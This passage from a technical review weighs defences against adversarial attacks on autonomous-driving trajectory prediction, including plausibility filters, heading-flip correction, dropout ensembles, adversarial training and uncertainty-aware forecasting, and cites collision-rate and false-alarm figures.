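Lou and colleagues don't report how often their filter raises false alarms in ordinary scenes. Parked cars could trigger them often. If noise moves a parked car's box by 5 cm between frames, the filter allows a heading change of less than 2 degrees, and ordinary detection noise could change the heading by more than that.

Recorded data gives some idea of how often a filter might wrongly reject real trajectories. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checked training trajectories against limits on tyre grip, acceleration, jerk and sideways speed. In four of its six traffic scenarios, between 84% and 96% of the trajectories passed every check. If a filter wrongly rejected 10% of trajectories and the ego vehicle was tracking 20 vehicles, it would reject two of them at any moment on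 average. Better tracking would reduce this number. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found the fewest impossible trajectories for other road users in Waymo's data, and found that in Argoverse 2 even the recording car's own trajectory was sometimes implausible.

Tracks produced live are probably worse than those in these datasets. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) describes how detection noise can break tracked trajectories into fragments or make them lose their direction of motion.

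After rejecting another car's history, the ego vehicle must still decide how to respond to that car. Replacing the other car's latest states with predicted ones is safe if it is parked, but could hide the start of a real emergency stop. Smoothing has a similar drawback. According to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), the processing that removes noise from Waymo's published trajectories also suppresses abrupt braking for hazards.

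Correcting a known fault can be better than rejecting the trajectory. Ordinary detectors sometimes report a car as facing backwards. The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) corrects this by adding a half-turn whenever the detected and tracked headings differ by more than 90 degrees. The same correction would reduce a false turn of 3 radians (about 172 degrees), typical of the reversals that Lou and colleagues caused, to about 8 degrees. It might therefore block part of their attack without any false alarms, though it would not correct the shifts in position.

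Other defences also had drawbacks. Lou and colleagues reduced the collision rate from 40% to 18% by running the detector five times with random parts of the network switched off, which takes much more computing time. Adversarial training reduced the collision rate only to 35% and slightly increased the error in ordinary scenes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, 2026) keeps every observation but gives the prediction model the tracker's uncertainty estimate for each one, so the model can rely less on doubtful positions. The method doesn't have to accept or reject a whole history, and a real emergency stop remains visible. However, it is meant for unintentional errors and would probably give little protection against a false position to which the tracker assigns low uncertainty.
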